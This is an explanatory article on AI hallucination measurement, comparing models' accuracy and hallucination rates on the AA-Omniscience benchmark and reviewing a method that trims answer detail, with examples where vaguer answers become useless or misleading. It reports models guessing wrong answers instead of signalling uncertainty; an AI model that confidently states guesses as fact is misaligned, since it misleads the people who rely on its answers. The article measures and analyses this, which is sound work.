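On the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at max effort has the highest accuracy, 79%. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67. This implies that it got about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, is therefore roughly 57%. The lowest rates are 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. So a low rate doesn't require much knowledge, and a model that declined every question would score 0%.

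The rate can also rise without new errors. If Fable 5.2 correctly answered the roughly 9% of questions that it now declines or answers only partly, its errors would stay at 12% of the test, but its hallucination rate would rise to 100%. Readers should therefore also look at accuracy and the net score.

An earlier comparison on the original version shows the usual trade-off. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 at max effort was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). Fable 5.1 therefore gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per hundred questions.

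However, more accuracy does not have to mean more guessing. Also on the original version, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at max effort had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

These figures are only indirect evidence about detail. A model that guesses when asked directly for a date may well also put a doubtful date in a biography, but the test does not measure this. The model can leave a date out of a biography without expressing uncertainty, which it can't do when a short question asks for the date.

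### When less detail fails the user

A vague answer can be accurate and still useless. Someone who asks how much of a medicine to take needs a number, not "a moderate dose". With a threshold of 98, Selective Abstraction left a biography of Cukor with the statement that he "was an older adult" at the end of his life. Goren and colleagues also tried the method on a question about a friend who had stopped replying after an argument. The original answer was that the friend might be upset, overwhelmed or busy. At a threshold of 90, this became only that the friend "might be experiencing something".

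Leaving out a detail can also mislead. When asked about the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity campaign, Qwen3-30B wrote that it raised $115 million in eight weeks and a further $2.8 million during the 2010s. At a threshold of 90, the first figure disappeared and the second remained, so a reader would conclude that the campaign had raised only $2.8 million. Checking the new answer claim by claim would not reveal the problem, because the $115 million figure is no longer in it.

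Goren and colleagues tested usefulness more systematically on 100 pairs of answers, each an original and its less specific version. Three runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, which could look up facts on the web, judged which answer would be more useful to the person asking. The less specific version won 58 times, lost 21 and tied 21. A person who judged 30 of the pairs agreed with the majority verdict on 25.

The result depended on which model wrote the answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the less specific version won 18 of 20 comparisons and lost none. For GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the study, it won 3 and lost 12. In many of the losses, the two versions were about equally correct, and the original had more specific information or was better organised. The sample is small, but it suggests that cutting detail helps accurate models less, because more of what they cut is true.
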